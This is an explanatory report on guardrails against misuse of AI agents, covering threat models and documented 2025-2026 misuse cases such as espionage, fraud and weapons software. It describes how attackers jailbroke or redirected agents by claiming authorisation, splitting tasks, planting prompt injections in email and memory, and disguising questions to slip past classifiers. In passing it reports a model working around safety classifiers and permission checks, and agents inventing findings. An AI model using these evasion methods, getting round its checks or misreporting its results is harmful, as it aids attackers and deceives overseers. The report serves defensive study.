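# Guardrails against the misuse of AI agents, and whether industry practice can mature in time

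## What guardrails for AI agents are and what they are meant to stop

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). Guardrails are measures that developers add to the model, or to the product around it, to prevent, block or detect misuse. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm. Many sources call guardrails "safeguards" or "mitigations". They include training a model to refuse certain requests and checking a customer's identity.

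Guardrails for AI agents are a young practice. In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, catalogued its members' methods in *Frontier Mitigations* and called the state of these measures "nascent". Agents have become much more capable since then. In *Claude Fable 5.2*, the AI company Anthropic advertises its current top model as able to work on an engineering problem for days while coordinating more than a thousand subagents, helper agents that each take a piece of the job.

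### From answering to acting

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, a developer puts the model inside a loop run by an ordinary program. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs. If the reply is a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for its next reply. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call.

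Anthropic gives a small example in its developer documentation. A user asks an agent to fix failing software tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports that the job is done. That takes four passes through the loop. Other companies use much the same design. In GitHub's *The agent loop*, each pass is one call to the model, which receives the full history every time, including earlier tool results.

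The model can act on the outside world only through a program that carries out its tool calls, and a developer can put a check at that point. Whatever a tool returns, such as a web page, an email or a file, enters the same stream of text as the user's instructions. Anyone who can edit that page or send that email can therefore add text that the model will read.

An agent's ability to act also changes what misuse can achieve. A chatbot can explain how to break into a server, but most readers lack the skill or patience to do it. An agent can run the commands itself, read the error messages and try something else. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a safety report published with those models in September, sorts cyber risk along similar lines. In its Tier 1, a model gives meaningful technical help with known attack techniques but still needs human input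 to complete a large operation. In Tier 2, the model conducts the whole operation autonomously and develops new offensive capabilities. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 and said it was getting closer to Tier 2. In one test, the model received crashes found in a version of Firefox and had to turn them into working attacks. It succeeded in 245 of 250 trials, though the test left out some of the browser's normal defences and a later version had already fixed the flaws.

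An agent's harm can also be spread over many steps that each look fine. For example, listing the machines on a network, checking which software versions they run and looking up a published flaw are all routine tasks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that guardrails tend to rely on the assumption that harm will show up in an individual prompt or response, and that this assumption fails for agents.

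Attackers can get material past a model's guardrails by splitting a forbidden task into pieces that the rules allow, but in one test this saved them less effort than one might fear. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's guardrails, spent about 74 hours on it and reported 11 candidate breaks. In ten of them, the testers had split the task this way and never showed the model the target or the overall aim. Six of those ten sessions produced no working attack. The other four did, but only after a lot of manual work and with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

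### One request through a guarded product

An agent told to "scan this company's servers and get in" could be working for a criminal or for a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their own systems and report the weaknesses. *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) describes agents built for this work, which run shell commands and call security tools. Skills that serve both attackers and defenders are called dual-use, and Anthropic says this is why cybersecurity is particularly hard to guard. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the company sorts cyber requests into four groups (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign) and responds differently to each.

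A guardrail can act on the request in six places:

1. Training happens before anyone types anything. The developer teaches the model to refuse requests of this kind, and may also remove dangerous material from the data it learns from.
2. An input screen examines the request on arrival. A classifier, which is a model or component that scores text or actions as harmful or harmless, can trigger a block or send the request to a fallback model, a weaker model that answers in place of the strongest one.
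3. A tool-call check sits between the agent's request to run a network scanner and the scan itself. A simple rule might permit scans only of addresses that the customer has proved they own.
4. An output screen examines what the agent is about to hand over, such as a report containing a working attack program, and can hold it back.
5. Account controls settle who gets which version of the product. A security firm that has proved its identity and purpose may get an agent that accepts the job, while an anonymous subscriber gets one that declines.
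6. Later review works from stored records. Staff or automated monitors can notice that one customer has probed forty unrelated companies, which no single message would reveal, and close the account.

Anthropic's products have most of these guardrails in some form, and the published figures illustrate why one is not enough. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a coding agent on 61 malicious requests, ten times each, with no safeguards beyond the model's training and the product's standard instructions. The model refused 90.3% of the time. It also completed 98.4% of a matching set of dual-use and benign requests, so it was not refusing everything that sounded like hacking. For a company with millions of users, failing to refuse about one malicious request in ten is a lot.

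Anthropic therefore screens traffic to the public version, Fable 5.1, in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text, and picks out traffic related to cybersecurity. A separate classifier then examines that traffic, and on most interfaces a flagged request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also controls access by account, which is why the model has two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the latest pair are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cyber and biology guardrails and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default for later review.

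Tool-call checks are the type of guardrail most specific to agents. In the design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), for example, a guardrail receives the agent's plan and proposed call, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it back with corrective feedback. If the agent keeps trying without fixing the problem, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. These checks can miss some actions because, as Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) point out in *guardscope*, a control can only evaluate actions that cross the point where it sits. If an agent writes a script that opens its own network connection, that connection may never pass through the checkpoint that inspects tool calls.

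Other sources group guardrails differently. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, lists five practices, including the tests that developers run before release, because the results shape the other guardrails. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) uses only two categories. Its input guardrails cover tool results and stored memory as well as the user's messages, and its output guardrails cover tool calls as well as answers. This grouping is reasonable because a tool result is another input to the model and a tool call is another output.

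Developers usually combine several guardrails so that one can catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail on different attacks. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were unrelated, but they would still miss 10% if the same disguises worked against both.

### Who is behind the harm

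An agent can do harm in three quite different situations, and the same guardrail may be useful in one and useless in another.

In the simplest case, a user misuses their own agent, as the criminal with the server request does. The user is the adversary, so refusals, identity checks and account bans make sense. Such users often try jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its guardrails forbid.

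In the next case, an outsider hijacks someone else's agent, usually through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read. Anthropic gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to a certain address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the hidden text and, if the attack works, forwards the messages. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim.

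Here the user is the victim, so checking the user's identity doesn't help. The action may also look harmless, since people often forward their own messages. The guardrail has to determine where the instruction came from. Anthropic's products use detectors that inspect tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls.

Finally, an agent may do harm that nobody asked for. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in under 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The company judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own. Researchers usually discuss such behaviour as misalignment. Some guardrails against misuse also help against misalignment. The Frontier Model Forum notes that detection methods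 can serve both purposes, and a locked-down environment limits damage whatever the cause. But the adversary is different, and so is most of the research. This report covers misuse, both by users who turn their own agents to harm and by outsiders who hijack other people's agents.

### Measuring a guardrail

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. It means little without the number of attempts. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a set of prompt injection attacks against several models. According to Anthropic, the attacker's chance of success against Claude Opus 5 was 0.4% with one attempt, 3.6% with ten and 4.8% with fifteen. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which for 0.4% and fifteen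 attempts is about 5.8%. The measured figure is a little lower, probably because some tasks resist nearly every attack and others are much easier to attack. A rate that looks negligible for one attempt can still be a concern when an attacker can try many times.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a guardrail wrongly flags. Lowering it tends to raise the attack success rate, because most classifiers produce a score and someone has to choose the threshold for blocking. For example, a hypothetical product receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A strict threshold catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests, while a loose one catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

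| Setting | Attacks missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocked requests that were attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 | about 2,000 | 5% |
| Loose | 10 | about 100 | 47% |

The strict setting stops nine more attacks but also blocks about 1,900 more harmless requests, or roughly 210 for each extra attack stopped. Blocking that many is easily justified if the attacks are attempts to make a pathogen, but far from justified if they are attempts to write spam. Because attacks are rare, nearly everyone the guardrail stops is innocent, even with a false-positive rate of only 2%. A fallback model reduces the harm somewhat by giving innocent users a weaker answer instead of none.

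Developers sometimes change how strict a model's guardrails are after release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring dual-use work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A month later, Anthropic kept a wide safety margin in Fable 5.1's cyber guardrails and accepted that its classifiers would still block some benign requests.

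Neither rate measures how far a single failure spreads. A universal jailbreak is one method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. It is much worse than a trick that works once, because whoever finds it can reuse it on other tasks or share it with people who could not have found it themselves. Anthropic therefore grades jailbreaks on how many distinct tasks they work for, as well as how much ability the attacker gains, how much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack and how easily others could obtain it. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.1 in its 74 hours of testing.

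### Reliable, widespread and in time

The question for the industry is whether guardrails can become reliable and widespread before agents are so capable that failures do great harm. Reliable guardrails at one company would not be enough, because an attacker can pick whichever capable agent has the weakest guardrails.

AI products currently differ widely in how well they resist attack. On Gray Swan's prompt injection test, an attacker's chance of succeeding within fifteen attempts was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, 9.2% against the strongest model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% against most of the rest. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the comparison, and the test conditions may not have been identical across companies, but these factors are unlikely to fully explain such large differences. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter,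 are even harder to guard. Whoever runs one can leave out the screens and account controls, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that retraining on sometimes just dozens of harmful examples can undo a model's learned refusals.

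## Deciding which misuse to guard against

No developer can guard equally well against every kind of misuse, because each extra guardrail blocks some innocent users and the people who build guardrails have limited time. Developers therefore need a threat model, a written description of the attackers they expect and what those attackers could do with the product. A useful threat model covers who the attackers are, what they want, how much skill and patience they have, and what the agent adds to their abilities.

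The agent's contribution matters because many harmful things are easy to do without AI. Someone who wants to send a million spam emails can buy software for it, so an agent that refuses to help changes little. Breaking into forty organisations used to take a team, so an agent that lets one person do it contributes more. Researchers use the term "uplift" for the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system.

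An attacker's skill and patience affect which guardrails are worth building. A refusal may be enough to stop a teenager who tries twice, but it will barely slow down a state team that can spend weeks rewording its requests.

Some companies turn this kind of description into a score. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. An account could get up to 35 points for threat (the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection), 35 for vulnerability (how far the model and its interface could help with the harm) and 30 for actual or potential impact. Another company could reasonably choose different weights.

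### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organisations in several countries. The company judged the group to be Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes roughly 30 targets, including technology corporations, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

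The attackers wrote a program that split each intrusion into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave the jobs to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing their clients' defences. They relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so the new element was the coordination.

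People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and preparing an attack, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours going through a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to steal.

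The Claude agents often overstated their findings and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic called this unreliability an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The threat in this case was a patient, well-funded attacker who wanted secrets, already knew how to hack, and used the agent mainly for labour.

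### What attackers did in 2026

By 2026, attackers with far fewer resources were working in a similar way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) covers misuse it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report sorts the cases into seven harm areas: hacking, covert political influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, and distillation (here, secretly harvesting Claude's outputs to train a rival model). Anthropic picked the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical.

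In one of them, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use an AI model, so someone else paid for the computing and the traffic blended in with the real customer's. With Claude's help, the activist developed an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The activist breached at least 14 of the 42 organisations on the target list, then built a search engine over tens of millions of stolen records so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a particular political movement by name.

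A second case involved a group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. It targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components. Its agents monitored whether security products had begun to detect its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote and rebuilt the malware until the product no longer detected it. Defenders normally count on a new detection to slow the attacker, and this loop removes much of that delay. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instruction files.

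The weapons cases are quite different. A cell in northern Yemen already had rocket hardware and much of the expertise it needed but lacked programmers, so it used Claude Code to write guidance software. One Claude instance wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's guardrails blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding its purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude to work out what had gone wrong.

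Across the cyber cases, people kept control of the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets, reviewing results and turning stolen data into money. Anthropic also found that more autonomy did not always mean more harm. In several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. A threat model that covered only agents running unattended would miss those cases.

Anthropic describes uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. On speed, one criminal went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. On scale, another collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. Depth is roughly how far an attacker can get into a system or a technical problem. For example, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates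 found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Nobody ran the same operations without AI for comparison, so investigators had to judge how much the agents contributed to these results.

Intent can be even harder to judge than uplift. In one of the biology cases, a researcher at a credible institution used Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early if it arises naturally, or help someone make one. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists in these cases meant harm. When the potential harm is this severe, a developer may have to guard against an activity without knowing whether the person doing it is an attacker.

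Apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos. This is only somewhat encouraging, because Fable 5 came out partway through the period and the general public can't use Mythos. Two cases are better evidence that the guardrails themselves had an effect. Staff at Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, tried to extract Fable's cyber abilities, gave up, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged the guardrails there to be weaker. The bird flu researcher also ended up on two of Anthropic's weakest models. Pushing attackers onto weaker models helps only while those models are too weak to do the job.

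### How attackers got agents to cooperate

Anthropic's reports describe misuse that the company observed itself. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, got a view from the hackers' side. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that hackers had accidentally exposed their prompt histories online, including logs from machines running Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex.

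According to Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, the attackers usually just claimed to be authorised, and the model complied, so most of them didn't need a clever jailbreak. They said they owned the server, or that the work was part of a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws). One fraudster wrote the claim into the agent's persistent memory so that it would apply to every later session.

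The models sometimes refused, but inconsistently or too late. One Brazilian Portuguese speaker, who may have been doing legitimate security testing, asked an agent to run an attack program against a live website. The agent declined and asked for written authorisation. In other sessions, the claim "it's my own site" was enough for an agent to start password attacks. Another user, who knew little about programming, asked for a tool to stress-test a home network by flooding it with traffic. The model built a working tool and began to object only when it became clear that the user controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs.

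Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection". This probably overstates how badly guardrails perform in general, because the logs come from people careless enough to expose them and Talos doesn't report how many requests the models refused. But Anthropic found a similar pattern on its own platform. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, then did less well when the developer broke the work into harmless-looking pieces. A threat model should assume that attackers will lie about their purpose, since lying is easy.

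### How much skill still matters

These sources seem to disagree about how much an attacker's skill matters. Talos found that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they get out of AI. Novices built things that technically worked but had limited functions, and they couldn't improve them. In its September report, Anthropic argues nearly the opposite, that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Guru and colleagues found that technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of their risk score (*r* = 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

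The two findings differ partly because they are based on different measures. Talos assessed the quality of the finished product, while the risk score also reflects intent, the model's ability to help and potential harm. Both findings could be true if agents have expanded what novices can attempt more than what they can finish. So it still makes sense to worry most about skilled attackers, but it's no longer safe to treat unskilled ones as harmless.

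The tasks people give an agent may be a better guide to risk than how skilled they seem. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude for lateral movement, or spreading from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted high risk better than any other technique. Part of this gap surely arises because the score itself counts how harmful the activity is.

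### What misuse reports leave out

Other organisations' reports broadly agree that attackers now use AI routinely, though they emphasise different harms. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), deals largely with romance scams, other fraud and covert influence operations. Google's threat researchers concentrate on hacking. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, malware development and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). The May edition described "industrial-scale" use. That month Google also announced that it had, for the first time, found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed AI had helped develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google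 thinks it may have prevented this.

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it highly likely that AI tools would give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to break into systems by 2027. The 2026 cases suggest that this has already happened.

A developer cannot learn the actual rate of misuse from any of this. Companies can report only the misuse they catch, so reported misuse may rise because misuse has increased or because detection has improved. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study to 56% in the second, and they acknowledge that improved detection may explain some of the increase. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse.

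Each company also sees mainly the misuse of its own models. OpenAI notes in the post accompanying its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. Google sees somewhat more because its researchers also draw on Mandiant, its business that investigates break-ins for the victims. But misuse of an open-weight model on the attacker's own computer may leave no record with any AI company. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance platform covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but the government deployed the platform with other models, as Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports.

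The biggest gap in these reports is that they don't show how many would-be attackers gave up after a refusal. A count of refusals wouldn't show this either, because some refused users are innocent and others go elsewhere. Talos followed one Spanish-speaking attacker who spent a long time trying to persuade a guarded model to attack apps on Telegram, the messaging service. When the attacker stopped using that model, it would have looked like a success to the model's developer, but the attacker had switched to an uncensored model and got much further with it. In at least one case, the agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users.

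### A threat model for a coding agent

Suppose a company sells a coding agent that runs shell commands, has internet access and is open to anyone with a credit card. The record of misuse is too patchy for numerical probabilities but good enough to rank the main threats. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the cases above and one more from Anthropic's September report.

| Rank and threat | Attacker and aim | Skill and patience | What the agent adds | Likelihood | Damage |
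|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A user breaks into other organisations | Criminal or activist who wants data to sell or leak | Some skill; will lie and split up tasks | The labour of a small team | High | High: one person can hit dozens of organisations |
| 2. An outsider hijacks a customer's agent | Criminal who wants keys, code or data | Moderate skill; reuses one method on many targets | A way into the customer's systems | Medium | Medium to high, depending on what the agent can reach |
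| 3. A team hunts for unknown flaws in widely used software | State-linked or professional group | High skill; months of patience | Research around the clock | Low | Very high: one flaw can expose thousands of organisations |

The first threat has the strongest evidence, since Anthropic and Talos both found many examples independently. The attacker may also be using a stolen key, and checking the account holder's identity won't help then because the account belongs to a real customer.

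For the second threat, Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing environment, which then exposed its keys for several AI providers. The same attacker used similar techniques against roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. A coding agent that reads public code and has its owner's passwords would be an obvious target for this kind of attack.

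The third threat, finding unknown flaws, is rarer because few people can make good use of an exploit once they have it. The group with the two undergraduates is the clearest example. Their agents took apart the software of security products, guessed where flaws might be, wrote attacks and tested them on lab copies, repeating this until something worked. This threat ranks only slightly below the second, and should probably move above it if the product runs on a model as good at writing exploits as Mythos 5.1.

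Weapons software narrowly misses the list. The Yemeni cell did use a coding agent, but few such cases are known, and the attackers needed their own hardware and expertise. Bulk spam also misses the list because an agent adds little to it, though it is common. A company selling an agent to biology labs would need a different list, with help in making a pathogen at the top even if attempts were very rare.

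The threat model should also describe the honest users who look like attackers. For the first threat, these are penetration testers and people responding to a break-in, and blocking them does damage. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was dealing with a breach, its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data.

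## Screening requests and answers

Once a developer has decided which threats matter most, the obvious place to look for them is the text that goes into and out of the model. Developers train the model to refuse some requests, and many also run separate classifiers that can cut off its answer when it fails to refuse.

### Refusals learned in training

To teach a model to refuse harmful requests, a developer collects examples of them, pairs each with the desired reply and trains the model until it gives such replies. The training must also include harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, or the model will learn to refuse anything containing the word "kill".

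This training makes the model likely to refuse but doesn't guarantee that it will. The model has also learned to follow instructions and continue text naturally, and a jailbreak can use those habits to override the refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this problem competing objectives. For example, if a user tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation. The paper also found that refusals cover a narrower range of text than the model's other abilities do. A model that can read Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols, may answer a request in Base64 that it would refuse in plain English.

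Some users don't need these tricks. The hackers in Cisco Talos' logs mostly just said they owned the server, and the model had no way to check.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much refusal training achieves on its own. They built a large set of jailbreak attempts on chemical-weapons questions, using techniques such as ciphers and translation, and kept only those that worked on a model with no refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had refusal training, still gave a harmful answer to 86% of them. In a second test, they replayed a sample of prompts that human attackers had written, which succeeded about 16% of the time without refusal training and 14% with it. Both figures are low, probably because the attackers had reworded their questions so heavily that the answers were no longer much use. Newer models may well do better, but the gap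 is small enough to explain why Anthropic added a second guardrail.

### From a written policy to a trained classifier

A classifier only has to label text, so an attacker can't exploit a tendency to be helpful. It can still make mistakes, but an attacker now needs the same words to work against both the classifier and the model it protects.

Anthropic's current classifiers descend from the 2025 design by Sharma and colleagues. That design starts with a written policy, which Anthropic calls a constitution, listing kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. In the chemical-weapons version, the blocked list includes buying restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. The allowed list, which keeps the classifier from blocking chemistry in general, includes common medications, household chemicals and high-school chemistry.

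The classifier then needs many thousands of labelled examples, and real attacks are too rare and too varied to supply them. So Anthropic has a model without refusal training write requests for every item in the policy, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. Software then multiplies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks. A further model uses descriptions of jailbreaks to generate new ones, including attacks that take several turns. Anthropic also adds a large pool of ordinary text, labelled harmless, to reduce false positives.

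The main advantage of this process is speed. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the policy, generate new examples and retrain the classifier without waiting for a real attack. However, the classifier inherits any mistakes in the policy. If the policy is too broad, for example, the classifier will be too.

### Scoring text as it arrives

The 2025 system used two classifiers, both retrained language models. The input classifier checked the user's whole request before the model answered. It looked for forbidden topics and for attempts to set up a code, since an encoded answer could get past a check of the answer alone.

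Screening answers is harder than screening requests because users expect to see an answer while the model is still writing it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

The text already on the user's screen stays there, and a stopped answer cannot resume. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If *z*ₜ is the classifier's raw score after token *t*, and σ is the function that turns a raw score into a probability between 0 and 1, the classifier's verdict at that point is

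*p*ₜ = max(σ(*z*₁), σ(*z*₂), …, σ(*z*ₜ)).

The verdict is the highest score so far, so a single overconfident score in the middle of a harmless answer counts as a full error. Training on this maximum from the start proved unstable, so training began with the individual score at each token and shifted gradually to the maximum.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds by trying many pairs, one for input and one for output, and keeping the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. Under one limit, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by no more than half a percentage point on multi-turn chats from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

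When a classifier flags a request or answer, the product can refuse, stop the answer midway, pass the request to a fallback model, or let it through and keep a record for review. The surrounding software has to carry out that decision properly. In Anthropic's tests, one person seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the harmful answer and a bug had let up to 128 more tokens through afterward.

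### What the first version achieved

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated and, by Anthropic's estimate, spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give, and nobody got all ten answers with one method.

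That early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more selective version that screened for chemical weapons content and needed less compute. It cut the success rate of the automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to under 5%, refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

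The 3,000 hours and the 0.38% belong to different systems, though people often quote them together. The 0.38% comes from the selective version, which the human attackers never targeted. It covers only chemical weapons, and when the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The results still show that classifiers add a lot to refusal training, but they don't show that a single system both kept false positives low and withstood determined attackers.

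The bounty measured success across all ten questions because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of getting a full answer about each step, the chance of getting full answers for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues add that a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. This reasoning is less reassuring for hacking agents, because a failed attack on a server usually produces an error message within seconds and the agent can try again.

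### The 2026 design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two ways around the older system. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden question through harmless material, for example as pieces of a computer program, and asks the model to put it together. The question reaches the input classifier only in fragments. In the other, the attacker has the model answer in riddles or call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so what reaches the output classifier looks like a cooking recipe.

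Both tricks make the model less capable, which helps defenders somewhat. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 49% under one such disguise and 32.3% under another. But because the loss varies by disguise, attackers can look for one that weakens the model even less.

The main fix was an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that produced it. It can then catch a recipe for "food flavorings" when the request shows that the term is code for something else. This worked better than the older pair of classifiers but used 50% more compute.

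To reduce the computation needed, the researchers arranged two classifiers in sequence. The first uses little computation and screens everything, passing anything suspicious to a more computationally intensive classifier that makes the final decision. The first classifier can produce more false alarms because they only trigger a second check.

The first stage that required the least computation was a probe, a simple formula applied to internal numbers that the guarded model already computes as it processes and generates text. At each token, the probe calculates σ(*W*·ψₜ + *b*), where ψₜ is the list of those numbers and *W* and *b* are weights learned in training. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

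The labels used to train the probe apply to whole conversations, but a harmful conversation often has an innocent opening. If two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 50% on the opening they share. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave the most weight to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful, and very little to the rest. They also averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger it.

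In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a classifier also scores it. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Pairing two ordinary classifiers helped less because their results matched more often.

The researchers compared four systems. In the table below, a serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

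| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (older system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The cost figures for each system are relative to the other systems. If the older pair added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 tests, the newest system would add slightly less than 1%.

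The cost saving is much better established than the security gain. In 198,000 attempts, the older system's rate of serious breaks would have produced about 3.7, and the rate for two classifiers in sequence would have produced 1.7. The new design's single break is lower than either but could easily be luck. Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A fair reading is that the new design is at least about as strong as the old one and cheap enough to run on everything.

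Both papers tested conversations about weapons, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that performance in other settings was an open question. Agents are one such setting. An exchange classifier can connect two halves of a request within one conversation, but not fifty innocent-looking jobs that an attacker gives to fifty separate agents, as the 2025 espionage group did.

### Screening models that anyone can download

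A small company can use an existing screening model instead of building its own. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is a language model retrained to label a user's message or an AI assistant's reply as safe or unsafe and, if unsafe, to give the category of harm. Developers can change the list of categories in the instructions, though Llama Guard is most reliable on categories close to those it was trained on.

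OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, from October 2025, goes further in the same direction. The developer writes a policy of any kind, and the model reads it with each piece of content, reasons about how it applies and gives a verdict. The developer can therefore change the policy by editing a document, without new examples or retraining. That suits a company whose rules change often or that has few examples of the harm it worries about.

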